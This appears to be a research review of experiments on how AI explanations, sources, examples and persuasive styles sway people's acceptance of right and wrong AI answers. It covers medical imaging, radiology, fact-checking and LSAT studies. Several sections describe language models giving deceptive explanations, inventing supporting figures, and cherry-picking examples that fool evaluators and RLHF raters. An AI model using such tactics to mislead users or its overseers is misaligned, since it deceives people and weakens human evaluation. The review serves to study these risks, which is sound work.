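Most published studies of explanations in medical imaging report more favourable results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect on decisions. The effect was positive in 23, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one.

These counts weigh against the experiments above, but they don't show that explanations helped evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones, since following a mostly accurate AI more readily also raises overall accuracy. Khanna and colleagues' experiment would count as positive on overall accuracy, despite the harm when the AI was wrong. Only six studies in the review measured safety. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one showed no effect.

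People can also value explanations that barely affect their decisions. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants tried to identify genetic conditions from photographs of faces. All saw the AI's predictions, and some also saw which parts of the face had influenced the AI. Participants found the help useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, although such agreement does little to help evaluators find their own mistakes. The help had limited impact on participants' overall performance.

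The strongest evidence that written explanations can help comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from descriptions and scans. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a short standard answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

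One case involved a 59-year-old woman with a painful right eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass behind the eye and others in her liver. The step-by-step explanation connected her long blindness and the masses to a melanoma that had begun in the eye and spread. This was essentially the right diagnosis. The ranked list put a different kind of cancer first and didn't include melanoma.

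Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw standard answers. Ranked lists were about as long as the step-by-step explanations but did not clearly improve accuracy over working alone, so length alone can't explain the benefit.

But the comparison is difficult to interpret because, as the woman's case also shows, changing the format changed the diagnosis as well as the explanation. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained its reasoning step by step, 75% when it gave a standard answer, and 65% when it ranked several diagnoses (counting only the first). If radiologists had copied the AI, those with step-by-step explanations would have been five points more accurate than those with standard answers. The remaining two points of their advantage are well within the study's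 margin of error. The advantage over standard answers also fell to 2.5 points when the researchers accounted for how long the radiologists took and how much text they read and wrote.

The researchers conclude that step-by-step explanations help physicians find and correct the AI's errors. This is plausible for the radiologists, who had almost 14 years' experience on average and could compare each step with the scan and their own knowledge. The lay people judging moles were much less able to do this. But higher overall accuracy could also come from following better advice, and expertise isn't the only difference between the two studies.

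A fairer test would give everyone the same answers and vary only the explanations. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends a similar comparison of predictions shown alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. It also recommends recording when people overrule the AI, which would show whether explanations help them reject its mistakes.

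## Which forms of AI explanation change judgements, and how?

There seems to be no published experiment that keeps an AI's answers the same and changes only whether the explanations are specific or general. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, partly fits this design, since participants saw correct and incorrect AI verdicts with different explanations. But one explanation dealt with the AI's verdict and another with its uncertainty, so they differed in subject rather than specificity.

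The available evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it is about which explanations people prefer, and the rest is about features that often accompany specific explanations, such as sources, citations, examples and length.

### Preferences for specific and general reasons

The closest comparison comes from marketing research. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between specific and general explanations of automated decisions about online advertisements and loan applications. A specific explanation for showing someone an advertisement might list websites the person had visited, while a general one might mention an interest in sports. People preferred specific reasons for loan decisions and general reasons for advertisements. Those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking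 preferred specific reasons more strongly.

Ramon and colleagues had predicted the difference between loans and advertisements. Someone who has applied for a loan is already thinking about particulars, while someone who sees an advertisement may not have thought about buying anything yet. People may also dislike a list of visited websites because it feels intrusive, however well it explains the decision. The study measured how much participants liked the explanations and did not ask them to decide whether an answer was true.

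Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024), in *Why should I trust you?*, varied how much detail people saw about recommendations from AI-based services. People who saw more detail felt they understood the system better and felt more assured about it. The researchers had expected detail to overload people and make them feel they understood less. The link between detail and felt understanding was weaker when people had to request the explanation than when it appeared automatically. Because people can feel they understand something when they don't, these results don't show whether detail helps people spot a bad recommendation.

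There is also a little evidence about how explanations affect behaviour. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how a case would have to differ for the AI to reach another decision. If a loan application was rejected, a "point" explanation might give a single income at which it would have succeeded, while a more general "interval" explanation would give a range of incomes. Only interval explanations significantly increased how often people relied on the AI compared with no explanation, and only when participants could see all the information about the case. Point explanations showed a similar trend, so the result doesn't establish that ranges increase reliance more than single values do.

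### Explanations and sources

Sources are specific support that evaluators can look up. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of sources from that of explanations. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. To produce the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

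The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, with d′ and c calculated from those shares. The last column gives participants' average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well Theta justified its answer.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination d′ | Criterion c | Rated justification (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 2.58 / 2.81 |
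| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 5.52 / 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | −0.55 | 4.45 / 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | −0.79 | 5.99 / 5.44 |

Participants who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which is why d′ is negative. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

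Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, shifting the criterion by about a quarter of a standard deviation whether or not sources were present. They slightly improved participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones when there were no sources, but slightly reduced it when there were. Without sources, participants also rated the justifications of right and wrong answers almost identically, so a high rating was little evidence that the answer was right.

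Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and somewhat more likely to accept right ones. The rise for right answers was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was (p = 0.002). Sources raised discrimination between right and wrong answers by about half a standard deviation when there was no explanation and by about a quarter when there was one.

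Sources may have helped partly because people read them. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click. But the people who clicked may already have been more careful, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Some participants took the presence of links as a sign of credibility. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or broken links might not help and could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

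Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the AI is right. Adding one made people accept 6.5 percentage points more of the right answers and 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. By these figures, if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time, people would answer more questions correctly with both than with sources alone, though they would also miss more of the AI's mistakes.

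### When details contradict the answer

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the question about Brazil, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Another explanation supported the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third supported the claim that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but then mentioned echidnas as another.

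In all three cases, a specific detail exposed the mistake. The evaluator could check each detail without any outside source, because she only had to compare it with the answer. A vaguer explanation, such as "Brazil is by far the most populous country in South America", would have given her nothing to compare.

Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = 0.002). This is the experiment's best evidence that specific details can help people reject a wrong answer. But the researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so the three questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Participants also still accepted most of these answers, even though the explanations contained evidence against them. Readers of short stories likewise missed many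 contradictions, even when their task was to find them.

A model can also avoid the problem by leaving out the figures or by inventing ones that agree with its answer. For example, an explanation that put Brazil's population at 300 million would have supported the wrong answer.

### Logically valid explanations for false claims

An evaluator who can't check the facts in an explanation can still judge whether they support the answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied how much this helps. In the study, 589 people each rated 20 statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true" (11,780 observations). Some people judged trivia and others judged news headlines. An AI then labelled each statement true or false, and for some participants it also explained why. Everyone received a mixture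 of honest and deceptive feedback and could then revise their ratings.

Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than incorrect labels alone did. They also changed people's beliefs more often than honest explanations did. As with the medical students, people who already leaned towards the truth may have had little room to change their beliefs when an honest AI agreed with them, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more convincing than the truth. Being more reflective or less trusting of AI did not reliably protect participants from deceptive explanations.

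People were less convinced by deceptive explanations that were logically invalid, meaning that the reasons appeared to support the claim but did not. This is encouraging, because evaluators can notice a gap in an argument without being experts on the subject. But noticing gaps doesn't protect them against valid arguments with false premises, which people found very convincing in earlier research cited by Danry and colleagues.

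Adding a general rule to an explanation can make it more persuasive by closing a gap in the argument, or less persuasive by making it clear what the argument assumes. If an AI says that Los Angeles must be west of Reno because it is on the coast, an alert reader may notice the gap. If the AI adds that coastal cities are always west of inland ones, the argument becomes valid, but the new premise is false. Danry and colleagues compared valid and invalid arguments, not general and specific ones, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

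Technical details can hide the same kind of gap. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis and mentions lyophilization and chromatography. Manufacturers do use both processes to make vaccines, so a reader who looks them up will find that part of the explanation correct. But there is no evidence that either process produces significant greenhouse gas emissions.

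### Citations, examples and tone

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tried to find out which features make an explanation for a wrong answer most convincing. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, on subjects from medicine to mathematics. The AI's answer was right for ten questions and wrong for 30, and participants rated how much they trusted it from 1 to 7. A language model wrote explanations that varied in four ways:

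- the reasoning, such as an analogy or example, a list of relevant features, a series of steps or a plain statement
- the evidence, which could be citations and statistics, an equation or proof, or just the model's own judgement
- the tone, which could be neutral, flattering or sympathetic
- the presentation, with or without visual emphasis.

Citations and statistics were the kind of evidence that most consistently increased trust, across nearly every subject. In mathematics and logic, equations were about as effective. People generally trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or sympathy. Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations work best when they resemble ordinary expert communication.

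Fan and colleagues found that people trusted explanations that used an analogy or example more than plain statements in business, politics, social science and mathematics, but not in biology, medicine or the physical sciences. The same was true of lists of relevant features. The researchers suggest that people find these forms useful in subjects that require interpretation or abstract thought. But they put analogies and examples in one category, and comparing an investment to a diversified basket is quite different from describing a client who made the investment. The results therefore provide little evidence about concrete examples alone.

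The skin-cancer experiment also compared examples with features, and similar images influenced lay people only slightly more than heatmaps did.

Fan and colleagues also ranked combinations of features. The two most persuasive combinations both used citations and statistics with a neutral tone, and people trusted wrong answers explained in these ways more than right answers, by 0.91 and 0.86 points. Three of the ten least persuasive combinations paired an analogy or example with an equation. These rankings are uncertain because each of the 126 possible combinations had only about 50 ratings of wrong answers. With so many small groups, some will have very high or low averages by chance.

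In about 65% of trials, participants attributed their trust mainly to the explanation. In those trials, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Participants could apparently tell right answers from wrong ones when they relied on their own knowledge, but not when they relied on the explanation. However, they only reported their trust and did not have to accept or reject answers. The researchers also removed the explanations that AI judges rated least trustworthy, so the remaining ones were probably more convincing than usual.

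An openly persuasive style seems to add little. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

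People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation. The increase was only marginally significant with persuasive explanations and smaller still with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because exaggerated language put people off. Accuracy did not differ clearly between any of the groups. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct, but even with this feedback, explanations had no clear benefit.

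### Arguments for and against the answer

Most AI explanations give reasons only for the answer provided. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations that also give reasons against it. Participants who had finished high school judged an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

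There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. Two saw an explanation written after the answer, which for one group gave only points in its favour and for the other gave points for and against it. The fourth group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and the fifth saw a summary of that trace. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

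| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this form improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The rates don't support that conclusion, because discrimination (d′) was just as high among people who saw the full reasoning trace. The main difference was that people who saw the trace used a looser criterion, so they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. The groups were also too small to rank the forms. The margin of error on each d′ is roughly ±0.4,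 which is larger than most of the differences in the table.

Two-sided arguments may still be better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Compared with the one-sided argument, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 11 percentage points and of right answers by about seven. Palod and colleagues also found that two-sided arguments were most useful to people who weren't confident they could solve the problem, while traces and summaries were most useful to those familiar with it.

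The study's measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, not the share of wrong answers that people accepted. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw only the answer. That group accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the one-sided argument, but it also accepted few right answers, so wrong ones made up a larger share of the answers it accepted.

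### Long explanations and empty ones

Specific explanations could appeal to people partly because they are often longer than general ones. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to favour longer, more detailed explanations, and that training on human preferences probably encourages chatbots to write them. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate language models' accuracy when they see the models' default explanations.

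Of the studies covered here, Palod and colleagues' experiment comes closest to comparing long and short explanations from the same source. People who saw the full reasoning trace accepted more right answers and slightly more wrong ones than people who saw its summary. But a trace also includes false starts and corrections that a summary may leave out, so the difference might not be due to length.

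Reliance on the AI differed between the three styles of explanation that Marusich and colleagues tested, even though the styles had fairly similar word counts, so length can't be the only feature that matters. Length is also hard to vary on its own. Marusich and colleagues report that asking a model to write more persuasively can change how much it writes, and that limiting its length can make it less persuasive.

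An explanation can also add words without giving a reason. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found explanations with little content compelling. An older experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since superseded, suggests that this depends on what else people can see. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters and judge headlines that an AI had suggested. The suggestions came in 11 styles. In one, the AI said only that it had thought carefully, and in others it gave a real justification or a deliberately false one.

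When participants rated each response separately, they trusted all the styles about equally. But when they ranked responses side by side, they placed real justifications above false ones, and both above the empty claim of careful thought. Some participants said the claim to have thought "long and deeply" made the AI less trustworthy.

This matters for RLHF because a rater who would accept an empty explanation on its own may reject it beside a fuller one, even if the fuller one is false. But the experiment can't show whether side-by-side comparison helps raters reject factual errors, because it used headlines, which have no single correct answer, and measured only how much people said they trusted each response.

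### Problems that contain their own evidence

Written explanations can be almost equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice. Among people with no experience of AI who saw text explanations, 76.7% switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% switched when they were right and it was wrong. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguished the two cases, of about 0.1, where 0 means not at all.

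The results were very different in an experiment on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and found the correct answer 47.5% of the time when it was wrong. Both figures were higher than with the prediction alone, with probabilities or with explanations written by experts. Overall accuracy with the model's explanations was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% with the prediction alone. The model's own accuracy was only 60%, so participants who saw its explanations can't simply have copied its answers.

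Since people accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong answers, d′ was at least 1.2, much higher than in the experiments by Kim and Palod and their colleagues. This may be because an LSAT logic question usually contains the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Someone who reads about Brazil's population or a drug's effects may have nothing to check the explanation against. If this is right, a specific explanation should help most when its details refer to material the evaluator can see. But this account doesn't explain why the experts' explanations did so much worse, with an overall accuracy of 55.5%.

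Participants also gave the model's explanations the highest ratings for clarity, understanding and trust. Higher ratings here went with a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment people liked explanations of wrong answers just as much as explanations of right ones.

The table compares how each form of explanation affects judgements of right and wrong answers. In results marked "trust" or "belief", people gave ratings instead of accepting or rejecting an answer.

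| Form of explanation | Effect on right answers | Effect on wrong answers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific instead of general reasons | Unknown | Unknown | No direct test; Ramon and colleagues measured preferences only |
| One-sided explanation, compared with the answer alone | More acceptance | More acceptance | Fairly strong for factual questions; Kim and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues agree |
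| Links to accurate sources | Perhaps slightly more acceptance | Less acceptance | Moderate; one large experiment by Kim and colleagues |
| Details that contradict the answer | Not tested | Less acceptance | Weak; three questions, not assigned at random |
| Deceptive explanation, compared with an incorrect label | Less belief in true headlines | More belief in false headlines; weaker if the logic is invalid | Moderate; one large experiment by Danry and colleagues |
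| Citations and statistics | Effect not separated from that on wrong answers | More trust | Weak to moderate; Fan and colleagues measured ratings only |
| Analogies and examples | Effect not separated from that on wrong answers | More trust in some subjects | Weak; one category combined the two |
| Persuasive instead of neutral style | No clear benefit | No clear benefit | Moderate for accuracy; weak for right and wrong answers separately |
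| Arguments for and against, compared with arguments for | Somewhat less acceptance | Less acceptance | Weak; 25 people per group in Palod and colleagues' experiment |
| Full reasoning trace, compared with a summary | More acceptance | Slightly more acceptance | Weak; same experiment, and more than length differed |
| Empty claim of careful thought | Not tested | Not tested | Weak; Sharma and colleagues found low trust in side-by-side rankings only |
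| Explanation of a logic question | More acceptance | Less acceptance | Promising, but from one experiment |

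## When do concrete examples make a weak answer look stronger?

An AI that wrongly says Los Angeles is further west than Reno can defend its answer by correctly pointing out that San Francisco, another city on the California coast, is west of Reno. To see why this example doesn't support the answer, an evaluator has to recognize that one coastal city being west of Reno doesn't mean they all are.

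### What one example can prove

An example can show that something is possible, as San Francisco shows that a coastal city can lie west of Reno. It can also make a rule easier to understand. A reader who finds "coastal cities are west of inland ones" too abstract can picture San Francisco to the left of Reno on a map. Finally, an example can refute a claim about all cases. San Diego is on the coast but lies east of Reno, at about 117.2° W, so the rule can't hold for every pair of cities.

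One example can't show that a rule holds generally, or that it applies to a different case. *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence* (Hoeken, 2001) describes two ways people argue from examples to such conclusions. Generalisation draws a principle from a series of cases, and its strength depends on the number of cases and how representative they are. Analogy moves from one case to another, and its strength depends on how similar they are. Hoeken imagines a debate about whether a second airport would boost the Dutch economy. A hundred countries that profited from a second airport are normally better evidence than two, but not if most of them are developing countries whose economies are very unlike the Dutch one.

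San Francisco is weak evidence under either argument. A generalisation from it rests on one city out of many. The analogy looks much better than it is because San Francisco and Los Angeles are both large Californian cities on the Pacific. But Los Angeles is more than 500 kilometres further down the slanting coast. San Diego, also in the south, would be a better guide, and it points to the opposite answer.

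The value of an example also depends on how someone chose it. Suppose a reader has no idea what share of coastal cities lie west of Reno, and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she picks n coastal cities at random and all of them lie west of Reno, a formula due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability that the next one does too:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If cities are picked at random, one that fits raises the reader's estimate of the share that fit from 50% to 67%, and fourteen raise it to 94%. But an AI defending an answer doesn't pick cities at random. If it searches for one that fits, it will find one whether such cities are common or rare. The example then gives the reader almost no evidence about the share, so her estimate should stay close to 50%.

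### Anecdotes against statistics

Communication researchers call a single case anecdotal evidence and a numerical summary of many cases statistical evidence. Real statistics should usually be more convincing, although a model can invent a percentage as easily as a story. Yet for a long time, reviews concluded that anecdotes persuaded people more. Hoeken cites a 1994 review by Baesler and Burgoon that found 19 experiments comparing the two. Anecdotes were more convincing in 13, statistics in two, and neither in four.

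Baesler and Burgoon suspected that anecdotes had been persuasive because they were more vivid than statistics. They wrote vivid and dull versions of both, and when they controlled for vividness, the statistics were more convincing.

Later meta-analyses also favour statistics in many situations. *Combining Anecdotal and Statistical Evidence in Real-Life Discourse* summarises two. Allen and Preiss pooled 16 comparisons in 1997 and found statistics more persuasive than anecdotes overall. Zebregs and colleagues pooled a partly different set of 15 comparisons in 2015 and found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while anecdotes influenced intentions more. A rater who only has to judge whether an answer is correct may therefore be less susceptible to anecdotes than a user deciding whether to follow the AI's advice.

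The influence of an example also depends on the subject. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 61 papers and found that anecdotes had more influence when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the issue involved their health, a severe threat or themselves. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health, or it affected someone else.

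Freling, Saini and Yang (2014), in a workshop paper titled *Involved but Inaccurate*, found that greater involvement in a decision made people rely less on anecdotes if it didn't make them feel vulnerable, but more if it did. On this evidence, a paid rater marking geography questions should give more weight to statistics, whereas a user asking about her own symptoms may be swayed by one patient's story. Neither prediction comes from a test with AI answers.

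Hoeken's own experiment involved little emotion. He asked 324 people to read a newspaper article about a plan to build a cultural centre in the Dutch town of Doetinchem. In the article, the mayor claimed that the centre would make a profit within four years. Each reader saw one of three kinds of support for the claim, all equally long:

- an example, in which a similar centre in Groningen had made a profit within four years
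- statistics from 27 centres around the country, which on average had made a profit within four years
- causal reasons, such as that a popular cinema in a nearby town had burnt down and its customers would need somewhere else to go.

Hoeken deliberately chose a poor example. Groningen is much larger than Doetinchem, has a university and is in another part of the country. Readers found the claim most likely when they saw the statistics. The example and the causal reasons were about equally convincing. The kind of evidence accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how far readers accepted the claim. Every group saw some evidence, so the experiment can't show whether the Groningen example convinced anyone.

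Readers rated the causal reasons as a better argument than the example, even though the two had the same effect on their beliefs. Ratings of the landslide explanations also didn't match people's views about what caused the landslide.

### Do readers notice a poor comparison?

Readers can apparently recognise that a comparison is poor and still give it as much weight as a good one. In *Combining Anecdotal and Statistical Evidence in Real-Life Discourse*, 286 residents of two Dutch cities read what they thought was a letter from their council. The Nijmegen letter proposed raising the price of litter bags by a euro and said that a higher price had improved waste disposal in another town. The town was either Tilburg, which resembles Nijmegen, or Wassenaar, which doesn't. Residents of Arnhem read a similar letter about a deposit on drink bottles.

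Readers' beliefs and attitudes did not differ significantly between those who read about a similar town and those who read about a dissimilar one. Of those who said how they would vote, 66.7% supported the proposal after reading about a similar town and 57.9% after reading about a dissimilar one. This gap was not statistically significant either, but the study was so small that it could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

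Some participants then had to say what they thought of the council's choice of example. Among those who answered, 73% approved when the town was similar and 28% when it was dissimilar. They answered after reporting their beliefs and votes, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking them earlier would have changed those beliefs or votes.

Earlier experiments found that similar examples were more persuasive when people read only a claim and its evidence. The effect disappeared when researchers put the same kind of argument in a longer text. AI explanations often run to several paragraphs, so evaluating them may be more like reading the longer text.

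Half of the letters also said that the government had tested the measure in fourteen towns, with good results in all of them. By Laplace's formula, fourteen successes should be far more convincing than one. But 63.6% of people who read about the full test supported the proposal, compared with 61.3% of those who read about one town alone. People may oppose a price rise even if they expect it to work, but reading about the full test also didn't clearly increase their belief that it would work.

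### When an example outweighs the statistics that include it

In most of these experiments, the anecdote added at least a little information, but Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) tested one that added none in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*. Participants read about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections relieved chronic headaches in 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches continued after the injection and who had no side effects. The success rate already implies that the injections failed for 127 patients, so reading about one of them shouldn't change anyone's view of the treatment.

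Line and colleagues nevertheless found that participants who read about Jamie thought the treatment was less effective, in two experiments with 431 people each and a third with 1,539. In the second, they told the comparison group explicitly that the injections had failed for 12.7% of patients, so the effect wasn't simply due to a reminder that failures occur. Adding a story about a patient who had recovered did not consistently cancel the effect.

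The third experiment added a diagram of 100 figures, coloured to show how many patients the injections helped. For some participants, a circle marked the patient in the story as one of the 100. The diagram raised people's belief in the treatment by about two thirds as much as Jamie's story lowered it, but it did not change the story's effect.

By contrast, a story about a patient who recovered had no detectable effect on people's confidence in the treatment when they also saw the statistics. But on its own, it made them about as confident as the results from all 1,000 patients did. They knew that the patient was in a trial and that her doctor had recommended it, which may have made her seem typical. An AI's example could therefore matter most when the explanation gives no figures.

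One objection is that people assume information is relevant if someone provides it, so participants might have taken the researchers' choice to describe a failure as a hint. Line and colleagues reply that favourable stories, which people may also have treated as hints, had no effect alongside the statistics. But those statistics were already very favourable, so a favourable hint had little room to change people's judgements. If the assumption of relevance explains some of the result, it is also a reason for concern about AI explanations, because evaluators may assume that an AI mentioned San Francisco because it is a good guide to Los Angeles.

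### How examples change estimates of frequency

Examples can also mislead readers about how often something happens. *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996) tested this with news about American family farms. Some readers saw case histories of failing farms only, while others saw failing and successful farms in their true proportions. Readers who saw only failures gave the least accurate estimates of how many farms were failing, even though the report also contained general information that could have corrected them. Their estimates were no better one or two weeks later.

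*Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994) used a magazine article about carjacking. Readers who saw examples in which the victims died greatly overestimated how often this happens. Yet they rated their version of the article no less accurate than other readers rated versions with less extreme examples. They had no independent way to check the article, but their accuracy ratings did not show that the examples had distorted their beliefs.

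Readers may judge how common something is from the examples even when the text states the true rate. In an experiment by Gibson and colleagues, a news report described nine travellers to an African country, six of whom had caught traveller's diarrhoea. Depending on the version, the report said that 67% or 33% of travellers caught it. In experiments like this, people's estimates generally follow the proportion among the examples instead of the stated rate.

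Concrete examples can also influence decisions. *When and why do people act on flawed science* describes a study by Borgida and Nisbett in which recommendations from a handful of students influenced which courses other students planned to take, while average ratings from hundreds of students did not.

Concrete examples may make a weak answer look stronger partly because they are easier to remember. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023), in *Stories, statistics, and memory*, found that stories come to mind more easily than statistics, so a reader who learns both a rate and a story may later remember only the story. Forgetting the rate may be less of a problem for evaluators who judge an AI's answer immediately than for users who act on it days later.

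The effect of examples may also depend on how readers think they were chosen. People generally expect journalists to choose representative cases and advocates to choose the ones that help them most, but it isn't clear which an evaluator expects from an AI. An evaluator who sees the AI as a neutral reporter will treat San Francisco as typical, although an AI that has settled on a wrong answer may choose examples much as an advocate would.

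### When it is reasonable to trust detail

There is a good argument for trusting people who give examples and other details, even though examples have mostly looked like a source of error so far. Someone who knows the subject can usually provide more detail. If right answers include detail more often than wrong ones do, detail is evidence that an answer is right, even if the evaluator never checks it.

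Bayes' theorem gives the strength of that evidence:

odds that the answer is right, given the detail = odds before × P(detail | right) / P(detail | wrong)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. P(detail | right) is the probability that an explanation contains the detail if the answer is right, and P(detail | wrong) is the same probability if the answer is wrong. If the ratio is 1, the detail is equally common in both cases and should not change an evaluator's confidence in the answer.

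The table compares an invented human expert with an invented AI model, for an evaluator who initially thinks the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong.

| | Human expert | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives detail when right | 80% | 95% |
| Gives detail when wrong | 40% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of detail | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| Chance the answer is right, given detail | 67% | 51% |
| Chance the answer is right, given no detail | 25% | 33% |

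An evaluator may have learned from human experts that detail doubles the odds that an answer is correct. If she would otherwise give an answer a 50% chance, she is right to give an expert's detailed answer 67%. If she applies the same ratio to the model, she also gives its detailed answers 67% when the right estimate is only 51%, so she overtrusts them by about 15 points. The error is smaller when she has other good evidence. If she knows that the model is right 80% of the time, detail should raise her estimate to only 81%, but the ratio she learned from experts raises it to 89%.

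The model also gives detail for almost every answer, right or wrong, so using the old ratio mainly makes her more willing to accept answers in general. A lack of detail would still be a useful warning, but the model omits detail from only 5% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones.

These percentages are made up. Some evidence suggests that real explanations can be similarly uninformative. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rated ChatGPT's justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally when there were no sources. But they rated each explanation as a whole and didn't count its details.

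### Do true human statements contain more detail?

The argument depends on detail being a useful sign that a person is telling the truth. Research on lying gives this some support. *Truth or lie* (Sarzynska-Wawer, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) cites a proposal by DePaulo and colleagues that liars give fewer details because they want to distance themselves from what they say. It also cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies by Hauch and colleagues, in which liars told shorter and less elaborate stories. One explanation is that lying takes mental effort, which leaves less for adding detail.

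Sarzynska-Wawer and colleagues asked 400 Polish speakers to argue both for and against their own views on subjects such as vaccination and immigration, making each case once in speech and once in writing. They analysed 1,498 of the statements. Those that went against the person's real views were shorter and used simpler vocabulary, but they were slightly more concrete on the linguistic category model, which Hansen and Wänke had used to word their trivia statements.

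Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2023) expected people to describe true intentions more concretely than false ones. In *Linguistic concreteness of statements of true and false intentions*, they analysed what 528 people in six earlier experiments said they planned to do. Neither of their two measures of concreteness distinguished true intentions from false ones. There is therefore little reason to treat concrete wording as a sign of honesty, though the amount people say may be a weak one.

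Even many features together are not very informative. Sarzynska-Wawer and colleagues trained computer programs to classify the Polish statements using 43 features, including vocabulary, parts of speech and the names in the text. Their best result was about 60% accuracy, on written statements. If the program is equally accurate on true and false statements, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. That would raise a probability of 50% to 60%, less than the 67% that detail alone justified for the invented expert.

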